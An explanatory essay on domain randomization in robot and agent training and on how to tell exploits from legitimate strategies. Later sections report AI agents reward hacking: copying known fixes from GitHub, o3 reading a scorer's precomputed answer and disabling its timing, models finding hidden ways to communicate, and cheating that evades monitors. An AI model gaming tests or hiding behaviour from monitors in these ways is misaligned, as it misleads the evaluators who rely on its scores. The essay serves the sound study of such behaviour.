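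| Probability of nominal conditions | Gallop's average | Trot's average | Average with the right gait each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 6 | 9.6 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 6 | 6.8 |

At p = 0.5, the gallop averages 5 and the trot averages 6, so training settles on the trot. If the real robot then matches the nominal model, the trot earns 6 where the gallop would have earned 10. The simulator contains no error in this example, and the gallop uses no trick. It loses only because half of the simulated robots are unlike the real one. Maximizing the worst case would rule out the gallop for any p below 1.

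The engineer controls p by choosing how wide the ranges are. If the gallop tolerates a 3% error in the robot's mass, and training draws the mass uniformly from within r percent of its nominal value, then p = 3/r. Training favours the gallop only if r is below 5.

Varying several parameters at once makes the gallop fail more often. Suppose the engineer varies five parameters independently, and the gallop works over 90% of the range of each. It then works in only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the simulated robots, so it can narrowly lose to a strategy that is 40% worse on the nominal robot, despite having a decent margin for every parameter.

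### Finding out which robot it is

The last column of the table shows a policy that can tell what conditions it is in before it chooses a gait. At p = 0.5 it gallops on half of the robots and trots on the other half, for an average of (10 + 6)/2 = 8. It loses no performance on the nominal robot, even though it trained on the same simulators as the policy that always trots.

Identification doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the policy judges the conditions correctly with probability q, whatever they are. It then averages 10q + 6(1 − q) on a nominal robot and 6q on any other, because a mistaken gallop earns nothing. At p = 0.5 the overall average is 3 + 5q, which beats always trotting if q is above 0.6. Taking time to identify the conditions is also worthwhile if it lowers the average score by less than the 2 points that perfect identification adds.

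A policy that sees only the present moment often can't identify the physical properties of the robot it controls. A heavy robot and a light one can have the same pose and speed, and the difference shows only in how they respond to a command. The policy therefore needs some record of its past actions and their results. In Fickinger and colleagues' definition, a policy chooses each action based on the whole history of the episode.

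Engineers can provide the record by feeding the policy a list of recent sensor readings or by using a *recurrent* network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. They can also add an *adaptation module*, a separate network that estimates the current conditions from recent movement and passes the estimate to the policy. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), a well-known 2021 method for four-legged robots, uses such a module.

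All of this depends on the conditions lasting long enough to be worth identifying. If the program draws a robot's mass once per episode, the first few steps reveal something about the rest. With sticky actions, the emulator makes a fresh draw on every frame, so remembering earlier delays does not help predict the next one. Memory also helps little when a robot's first stride has to be right.

### The Laikago's slower trot

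*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest measurement of the downside of randomized training on a real robot. Xie and colleagues trained policies for the Laikago, a four-legged Unitree robot, on a single nominal model, and the policies transferred to hardware without any adjustment. Earlier researchers had found that policies for the same robot and similar gaits failed when transferred directly from simulation.

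They then trained trotting policies while randomizing the stiffness of the motor control, the body's mass (within 20% of its default value) and inertia (within 50%), and the delay (from 0 to 20 milliseconds). The top speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 meters per second, both in simulation and on the robot.

This result is useful because both policies were run on the hardware. The faster trot worked there, so it did not depend on a flaw in the simulator, and randomized training had lowered the robot's top speed by about 18% without removing an exploit. The evidence is thin, though, because the paper gives one top speed for each kind of training, with no spread, and measures speed rather than total reward.

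Giving up speed did not reliably make the policies more robust either. In simulation, Xie and colleagues tested pacing policies from which they had deliberately withheld any estimate of the body's velocity. Randomization raised the delay these policies could tolerate from 12 to 38 milliseconds, but it lowered the extra load they could carry from 18 to 9 kilograms and the sideways push they could withstand from 22 to 13 newtons. The real robot's delay was under 4 milliseconds, so randomization had reduced useful strength to add protection the policies did not need. On the robot, these policies failed with or without randomization.

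Xie and colleagues conclude that engineers should randomize only the parameters that matter. When they randomized only the delay, the policy tolerated up to 32 milliseconds, compared with 17 without randomization. They also warn that running and jumping will probably have a wider reality gap than the gentle gaits they tested, so their success without randomization may not extend to the agile movements that are most likely to be fragile.

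### Wide ranges without an adaptation module

Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues show a similar comparison on another Unitree robot, the A1, in videos accompanying their paper *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization* (2024). They trained a policy with RMA's wide randomization ranges but without its adaptation module, and the resulting policy was conservative. With smaller ranges, the policy followed faster commands and moved more dynamically. They could not get a policy trained without randomization to work on the robot.

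This is roughly what the example predicts. RMA could use wide ranges because its policy had a module for working out which robot it was controlling. Without the module, the policy has to use one way of walking for the whole range, and training favours a cautious one. The comparison is only qualitative, because the videos don't include speeds or success rates. It also doesn't isolate the module's effect, which would require training with and without the module on the same wide ranges.

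Campanaro and colleagues wanted to replace the long list of randomized parameters with random forces. At first, they applied some of these forces to the body of a larger robot, the ANYmal C. Forces above 5 newtons (about the weight of half a kilogram), combined with small random twists, made training converge on *pronking*, in which the robot jumps with all four legs at once. Pronking withstood disturbances to the body well, but the researchers rejected it because it wastes energy and was unsuitable for the physical robot.

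The pronking policy would have passed an invariance test that consisted of pushing the robot. Pronking is not an exploit, since it doesn't rely on a mistake in the simulator, but it shows that a robust behaviour can also be one the designers don't want. The team solved the problem by applying the random forces only at the joints. The forces changed at every step in half of the simulated robots and stayed constant for the whole episode in the other half, which according to the paper teaches the policy to adapt implicitly.

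### Too little variation on a humanoid

The narrowest randomization ranges do not always give the best results in nominal conditions, so randomization must do more than make policies cautious. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) found this in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* with TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 180 centimeters tall and weighs about 100 kilograms. They trained policies with three sets of ranges and measured how far the robot's forward speed strayed from the commanded 0.8 meters per second.

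| Ranges | Friction and mass of body parts | Motor strength | Delay | Forward-speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | ±20% | ±10% | 0–5 ms | 0.345 |
| Reference | ±40% | ±20% | 0–10 ms | 0.201 |
| Wide | ±60% | ±30% | 0–15 ms | 0.265 |

The wide ranges increased the error by about 32% compared with the reference ranges, which Cha and colleagues attribute to conservative behavior. But the narrow ranges increased it by 71%. Sideways and turning speeds hardly depended on the ranges.

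The narrow policies probably did badly because even the nominal test differed from their training. The researchers trained the policies in one simulator, Isaac Gym, and tested them in another, MuJoCo, using the robot's measured properties. Even with identical masses, two simulators can calculate contact with the ground differently, and a policy trained with little variation is poorly protected against such differences. The best range is therefore the narrowest one that covers the mismatch the policy will meet.

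The error alone does not prove that the wide policies were cautious, because a robot that walks too slowly and one that lurches back and forth can have the same error. The paper's results are also inconsistent. In another test at the same commanded speed under nominal conditions, the policies with the reference ranges averaged only 0.42 meters per second. A robot that averages 0.38 meters per second below its target can't have an error of 0.201, so the two tests must have differed in a way the paper does not explain.

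Results from Cha and colleagues' own method suggest that a policy can be robust without losing precision. They disturb the simulated joints with forces that depend on the robot's movement, instead of varying the listed parameters. A small neural network with new random weights in each episode generates these forces. They disturb only half of the simulated robots and say this is necessary for learning a proper gait. The resulting policies had a forward-speed error of 0.134 in the nominal test. Under conditions somewhat beyond the reference ranges, they completed 98.4% of simulated walks, compared with 89.5% for conventional randomization.

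### When randomization costs nothing visible

Some robots seem to lose nothing from randomized training. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) compares policies for a robot that rides along trails. In simulation, the policy trained without randomization or noise survived about as often as the one trained with them, but was slightly slower, at 2.6 meters per second, even though the test had no randomization either. On the real robot, it caused strong vibrations and an immediate fall.

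The comparison used only one training run for each policy, so the small difference in speed may be chance. Even so, it suggests that a policy trained on one simulator is not always faster and more finely tuned than a randomized one. Variation can also help a policy escape a mediocre solution during training. The lap times of racing drones match the example better, because the general policy was somewhat slower than the specialized ones.

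*HuMBLE* (2026), a method for teaching humanoid robots to move like people, addresses both problems. Its early policies walked with stiff ankles, which worked in simulation, but on real ground the robots often stumbled when a foot landed at an unexpected angle. *HuMBLE* therefore adds random bumps to the simulated terrain. Because random variation might spoil the style of the movements, training starts on a flat surface, where the policy can learn the style before it has to cope with anything else.

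Randomization removes strategies such as walking with stiff ankles. This gait is physically realistic, and people use it in ski boots. But it tolerates only small changes in the angle of the ground, and the bumps caused larger ones.

### Language agents trained on typos and misleading tools

AI agents that use software tools face their own reality gap, because the programs they call to answer requests, such as a search engine or a database, may be slow, badly described or broken. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) contains 199 tasks and 22 ways to disturb them, each based on a reported failure or an earlier study. The disturbances include typos in the request, two tools with the same name, misleading descriptions, and error messages after the first call.

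They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on disturbed examples. The table compares it with a public version of the same model that others trained on clean examples using the same method.

| Training examples | Correct on clean tasks | Correct on disturbed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All clean | 63.8% | 40.4% |
| Half clean, half disturbed | 65.8% | 46.1% |
| All disturbed | 64.3% | 46.3% |

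Randomized training did not measurably lower scores in clean conditions, even for the model that saw no clean examples during this training. With only 199 clean tasks, each clean score is uncertain by about 6.5 percentage points either way, so a drop of a few points could have gone undetected. The improvement on disturbed tasks is much larger than chance would explain.

*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) reports that agents trained with unclear instructions and faulty tool responses also did better on ordinary benchmarks without noise. But how the noise enters training seems to matter. When the researchers removed their controls on it, all four scores in their comparison fell below those of a version trained with no noise.

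Language agents avoid the loss of performance in normal conditions that some robots show after randomized training, most likely because the disturbances rarely change the right answer. If a user misspells the name of a city, the weather tool is still the right tool, and an agent that handles the misspelling loses nothing when the spelling is correct. A robot, by contrast, can't gallop and trot at the same time. An agent can also read the request and the list of tools before it acts, which gives it much of the information that a walking robot has to discover by moving.

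The one change in strategy that Zhou and colleagues identify, persisting after an error, would also do little harm in clean conditions, because it affects behaviour only when errors occur. On tasks with error messages, the model trained on clean examples failed 808 times, and in 47% of those failures it gave up and told the user to try again later. The model trained only on disturbed examples failed 702 times and gave up in 34% of those failures, although its training had included no error messages.

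But these scores count only correct answers. An agent that checked every result twice would be safer with unreliable tools and slower with reliable ones, and neither table entry would show the slowdown. Zhou and colleagues also tested only short tasks and trained only one size of model. Their results show that randomized training does not always make an agent less accurate in clean conditions, but they can't rule out that it makes the agent slower or more expensive to run.

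### Caution is often the right choice

Most designers would be glad to have the trot in the example, because a fall can destroy an expensive robot or injure someone. The trot's loss is measured against the best policy for the real robot, which engineers usually can't find because they don't know ξ*. Their realistic alternative is a policy trained on one imperfect model, and such policies did not work at all on the A1 and the bicycle robot.

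For a company that sells thousands of robots, the distribution ν may describe its products. Some leave the factory with stronger motors, some carry heavier loads, and some walk on ice. If half of them are unsuitable for galloping and one fixed policy has to serve them all, then trotting is the better choice, because it gains 6 points on each of those robots and loses only 4 on each nominal one.

Engineers can partly avoid the loss of precision that randomized training can cause. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026), a set of lecture notes, presents the trade-off between robustness and precision as standard knowledge and warns that broad variation can make a policy conservative even on the nominal robot. For tasks that need precision, Lee recommends first measuring the robot's important properties, a step called *system identification*, and then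 randomizing only around the remaining uncertainty.

Fickinger and colleagues analyze an automated version of this advice. The method finds the distribution over ξ that makes recorded movements of the real robot most probable. They prove that, as recordings accumulate, this distribution converges to the robot's true parameters. In the example, that would push p toward 1, and the gallop would again be the better choice once p passed 0.6.

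The proof assumes that some setting of the simulator matches the real robot exactly and that the recordings are enough to identify it. Neither is guaranteed. For the humanoid robots that imitated athletes, for example, better values for the fixed parameters did not help with the hardest movements.

Where conditions keep changing, measuring them once isn't enough. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that training on a fixed range of conditions fails when the robot meets something outside that range, such as an unusually heavy load. The researchers adapt a learned model of the robot's movement to its current conditions and train the policy to match. In their experiments, two-legged robots coped with loads of up to 80% of their own weight and with a floor covered in oil. Widening a fixed range to include such extremes would probably have made the robots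 more cautious on an ordinary floor.

### What a missing strategy proves

Suppose an engineer trains one policy on the nominal model and gets a gallop, then trains another with randomization and gets a trot. The difference does not by itself show that the gallop exploited the nominal simulator.

Suppose an exploit earns 10 in the nominal simulator, through a false force, and 0 everywhere else. Its average is 10p, the same as the gallop's, so it also loses to the trot when p is below 0.6. The formula for π_DR contains only simulator rewards, which are identical for the exploit and the gallop. The gallop earns 10 and the exploit earns 0 on the real robot, which randomized training doesn't use. In this example, a strategy's absence after randomized training therefore doesn't change the odds that it was an exploit.

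Exploits may depend on a narrower set of conditions than legitimate gaits do. If so, randomization would remove them more often, and a behaviour's absence after randomized training would be some evidence that it was an exploit. But an exploit can also survive randomization. If a physics engine lets a robot's legs overlap at every mass and friction level, varying mass and friction won't stop the robot from using that overlap to slide. As Cha and colleagues point out, randomizing a simulator's parameters can produce only the disturbances that its equations allow.

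A strategy can also be missing because training never found it. Lee notes that too much variation can make learning needlessly difficult, and Muratore and colleagues warn that learning will fail if the noise is too strong. Even if a gallop would have the highest average, it might not appear if most of the simulated robots fall over during early, clumsy attempts at it.

A strategy's absence from a randomized run therefore does not show that it was an exploit. It may have scored lower on average over the ranges the engineer chose, or training may not have found it. Xie and colleagues could tell whether the Laikago's faster trot was an exploit only because they had also trained that trot and tried it on the robot.

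## Can the test be repaired?

A solution can fail in a new setting for many reasons, and the invariance test does not distinguish between them. Each of the four amendments below adds a step meant to do so. All four keep the test from rejecting some legitimate strategies, but none works in every case.

### Retune, then retest

The first amendment gives a failed solution a second chance: *call it an exploit only if nobody can make the same strategy work in the new setting by adjusting or retraining it.*

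Many of the earlier counterexamples pass. The attention kernels ran well on a second GPU once engineers searched for new settings, and Thompson's population of circuits needed only about seven more hours of evolution to work in a new region of the chip. Doyle's fragile controller passes too. If the true gain is 10% above nominal, the version with q = σ = 1 fails, but an engineer can repeat the calculation with the correct gain and get a stable controller that tolerates a further rise of about 5.5%.

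Retuning doesn't help when the new setting is too hard for any solution. If the test requires the standard safety margins, the X-29 probably still fails.

It is also unclear what counts as the same strategy. The racing drones that followed a fixed timetable completed their laps when engineers planned the flight with thrust in reserve, but they flew more slowly. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) describes a similar difficulty in computer science. Euclid found the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. Modern textbooks usually divide and keep the remainder, which takes fewer steps, yet most mathematicians call both methods the Euclidean algorithm. The paper argues that no precise definition can capture what people mean by "the same algorithm", because the meaning depends on their purpose. Two programs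 may be different to a programmer with little memory to spare but the same to a mathematician who needs only the underlying idea.

Small changes can add up. The sorting method quicksort picks one element of a list, called the pivot, and separates the others into smaller and larger ones. Some versions take the median of three elements as the pivot. Using five or seven instead hardly makes a new algorithm. But if the number keeps growing, the program eventually has to find the median of the whole list, which is nearly as much work as sorting it. Retraining a robot in small steps has the same problem, because each gait may count as the same as the one before even if the last has little in common with the first.

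Exploits can recover as well. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training environments in which AI agents fix bugs in public software projects. Some environments included each project's later history, so an agent could look up the fix. After the developers removed that history, they audited 66 sessions and found that in 24 of them the agent had downloaded the project or the fix from GitHub. Removing the history stopped the narrow strategy of reading the answer there, but not the broader strategy of finding the answer instead of working it out.

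Further training can also restore an exploit. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, recounts how OpenAI's models misused an internal software system during training. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses in July 2026 and continued training, but within days the models found another way to use the system to communicate. Some exploits will therefore pass the test if a strategy is described broadly, but a narrow description would fail legitimate strategies that needed substantial adjustment.

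### Change only the suspected flaw

The second amendment replaces the general perturbation with a targeted one: *build a copy of the environment that differs only in the suspected flaw, and call a solution an exploit if it fails there.*

Solutions that are merely fragile now pass, because the gain, temperature and motor strength don't change. Thompson made a similar repair when he corrected for the bias in his integrator. Circuits that just copied their input lost their score, but a circuit that could tell the tones apart still scored. Helff and colleagues did something similar by renaming the trains and changing nothing else.

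*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) applies the idea on a larger scale to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs that a project's own programmers have already fixed. It compares the public version, which can contain the project's later history, with a version that has the same files but no later history. If the agents don't use the leaked history, removing it should not lower their success rate by more than the usual variation between runs.

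The coding-tool company Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, which suggests that the restrictions do little to hinder legitimate work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a similar result from another group's repaired version of the benchmark. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes. Chance alone would produce about as many changes in each direction, so most of the 186 must have another cause.

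These comparisons measure cheating across a batch of tasks but are less reliable for a single run, as Jain's other results show. Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 of Opus 4.8's runs, and it concluded that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix. Those runs account for about 55 percentage points of the original score, yet the score fell by only 14 points when the agent could no longer look up the answer. Unless the agent found other leaks, it must have fixed most of those bugs by itself the second time. Rerunning the agent on each bug would therefore clear most of the runs in which, according to the auditor, it had copied the fix.

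The tester also has to know about the flaw beforehand. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by planting flaws so that software can detect their use with certainty. This works only for planted flaws, and nobody planted the one that let the sliding robot's legs overlap in simulation. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the false assumptions behind such flaws are more often details the designer never considered.

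When testers know the flaw, they can at least check that their fix is fair. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) presents a method that repairs an automatic grader after an agent has exploited it, then checks that an agent can still complete the task legitimately. A similar check would reveal a pass mark that no X-29 controller could meet.

A targeted change shows that a solution depends on some feature of the environment, but not whether that feature is a flaw. Suppose a tester suspects the electrical coupling between the cells in Thompson's circuit and finds a way to block it. The circuit would probably stop working and so would count as an exploit under the amended test, although Thompson knew about the coupling and approved of it.

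### Explain the mechanism

The third amendment asks for an explanation: *find out what the solution's success depends on, and call it an exploit if it needs something that is false of the intended setting. If it needs only true things, it is legitimate, however small its margins.*

This gives the right answer for the X-29, whose controller needs the actuators to be as fast as they really are, and for a racing drone that needs the full thrust of its motors. It also identifies the sliding robot as an exploit, because its legs had to overlap.

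The rule can catch exploits that a perturbation would miss. METR, an independent AI evaluator, describes an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast GPU kernel. The scoring program had already calculated the correct answer for comparison, and o3's code searched the running program for that answer and returned it. The code also disabled a step the scorer needed to measure running time. Moving this kernel to another GPU would probably not have exposed the trick, but anyone who understands the code can see that it needs an answer real users would not already have.

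It is not always clear whether a strategy relies on a false assumption or on a true one with a small margin. One version of Doyle's controller fails if the gain rises by more than about two parts in ten million. "The gain is 1" may describe a real machine well enough for most purposes, but "the gain will stay within two parts in ten million of 1" is almost certainly false. The controller needs the second statement to be true, so it relies on a false assumption even though it uses no trick.

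Thompson's circuit is even harder to judge because it depends on the physical properties of one small region of one chip at about 31°C. Everything the circuit needs is true there, but some of it is not true of every chip of the same model. The verdict therefore depends on where the circuit is meant to work. Thompson's experiment needed it to work only in that region, while a company selling modems would need it to work on any chip of that model. Thompson could also only suggest how some of the cells influenced the others, so a rule that requires a full explanation might never produce a verdict.

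Many exploits rely only on true facts about the test environment. Thompson's integrator responded differently to the two tones, so the circuits that copied their input relied on a real property of his equipment. The targets in CoastRunners do reappear, and the fix for an old bug is on GitHub. To call these solutions exploits, someone has to say that the designers did not intend them. Jain notes that some evaluations are meant to test how well an agent uses the information around a real codebase, and in those, searching the project's history may be part of the task.

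### Ask the designers

The fourth amendment is to *show the designers how the solution works and ask whether they accept it.* This criterion is close to the definition of an exploit, and several organizations that evaluate AI models now define cheating similarly.

In 2025 guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, Hamin and Edelman describe cheating as using a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. They say the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, not on what the model intended or understood. They distinguish *solution contamination*, in which a model finds information that improperly reveals the answer, from *grader gaming*, in which it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task. In the records of NIST's Center for AI Standards and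 Innovation (CAISI), successful cheating of either kind accounted for at least 0.1% to 4.8% of runs, depending on the benchmark.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts more weight on rules. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against the rules, whether or not the model means to deceive anyone. METR (2026) similarly counts exploiting bugs in the evaluation and using disallowed strategies as cheating.

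Most definitions from research on coding agents are similar. Gabor and colleagues define reward hacking as optimizing a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) looks at what the agent targets, such as weaknesses in the grader or the task setup. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tells an AI judge to look for manipulation of the evaluation instead of genuine work. None of these definitions mentions what happens when the environment changes. But Zhao and colleagues and Helff's team define hacking by failure on a second set of checks.

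Two reasonable definitions can still classify the same code differently. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) judges an agent by what an engineer could legitimately have reached. Remembering a fix from training data counts as honest under this standard, because the model already had that knowledge when the run began. Under CAISI's definition, the same answer could count as cheating if the task was meant to measure whether the model can work out a fix.

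How evaluators score cheating can greatly change a result. METR estimated how long a software task, measured in human working time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

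Some cases leave evaluators unsure. METR's 2025 report describes agents that wrongly assumed they had access to the answers to some programming problems and tried to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that it was not clearly cheating, because there were no answers to steal. Agreement between reviewers, which does not guarantee that they are right, depends on how fine the distinctions are. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports agreement among three AI reviewers on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.76 to 0.82 when they only had to flag or clear a submission, and 0.60 to 0.63 when they also had to separate honest from uncertain work and successful hacks from attempted ones. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), where researchers had planted the shortcuts, agreement between two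 AI judges was 0.90 to 0.96 on runs by three of the models tested.

The designers also need to understand a solution before they judge it. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, recalling that Go players at first thought Move 37 might be an operator's mistake. Players now consider it a reasonable move. Asking the AI model is no substitute, because the models AISI questioned described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

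Finally, the designers' reason for rejecting a solution matters. The LIGO physicists, for example, refused to install their optimal controller because of its small margins, not because of how it earned its score. The criterion in the fourth amendment therefore has to be whether the designers accept how a solution succeeds, even if its margins are too small for them to use it.

### Whether any perturbation is still needed

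Once designers understand a solution and have decided whether to accept it, another failed run matters to that decision only if it shows that they misunderstood how the solution works. Perturbations can test their understanding. Thompson worked out which cells his circuit used by holding cells constant and watching what happened. If engineers think a simulated robot jumps high because its legs are strong, they can weaken its motors and see whether it jumps lower. If the height barely changes, their explanation is probably wrong, and they may have been wrong to accept the solution.

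Engineers still need to know a solution's margins before they use it, because a legitimate controller can be dangerous to install.

### Choosing what to inspect

The best argument for keeping the original test is that people can't study every solution closely. A program can easily rerun thousands of solutions, without an explanation of how they work, and pass the failures to a person. Used this way, the test only has to get exploits reviewed early.

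METR already uses other imperfect signals like this. It looks for unusually high scores and has an AI model search for suspicious behavior. Both methods raise so many false alarms that METR uses them only to choose runs for people to review. Each also misses cases that the other catches. In one comparison, both found the same two cases of reward hacking, the AI monitor alone found two more, and the search for high scores alone found one more.

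The work a screen saves depends mainly on how often legitimate solutions fail it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 solutions, 20 are exploits, and 18 of those fail the test.

| Share of legitimate solutions that fail | Solutions to inspect | Share of inspected solutions that are exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 | 64% |
| 10% | 116 | 16% |
| 60% | 606 | 3% |

The reviewer finds 18 exploits and misses two in every row, but this takes 28 inspections in the first row and more than 600 in the last. In the last row, the reviewer might do almost as well by reading everything.

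About 1.5% of legitimate solutions failed on the coding problems used by Gabor and colleagues, which is close to the first row. On the unambiguous problems, the hidden tests would have narrowed 435 solutions to nine for review. Those nine included five of the eight solutions that had passed the visible tests by hard-coding answers or using a heuristic that did not solve the general problem. The other three, all heuristics, passed every hidden test. An AI judge was more accurate, but hidden tests usually cost less, and persuasive text in the submitted code can't change their results. Gabor and colleagues therefore suggest using hidden tests as a first filter in large studies. The GPU kernels were closer to the last row, because most of those that beat PyTorch on one chip probably did not beat it on another.

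Designers should inspect a strategy that fails the screen rather than penalize it automatically. Penalizing every failure during training could remove fragile strategies that they would have accepted, as wide randomization can. METR also warns that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating can teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It suggests that developers may do better to fix the scoring flaw that made the exploit possible.
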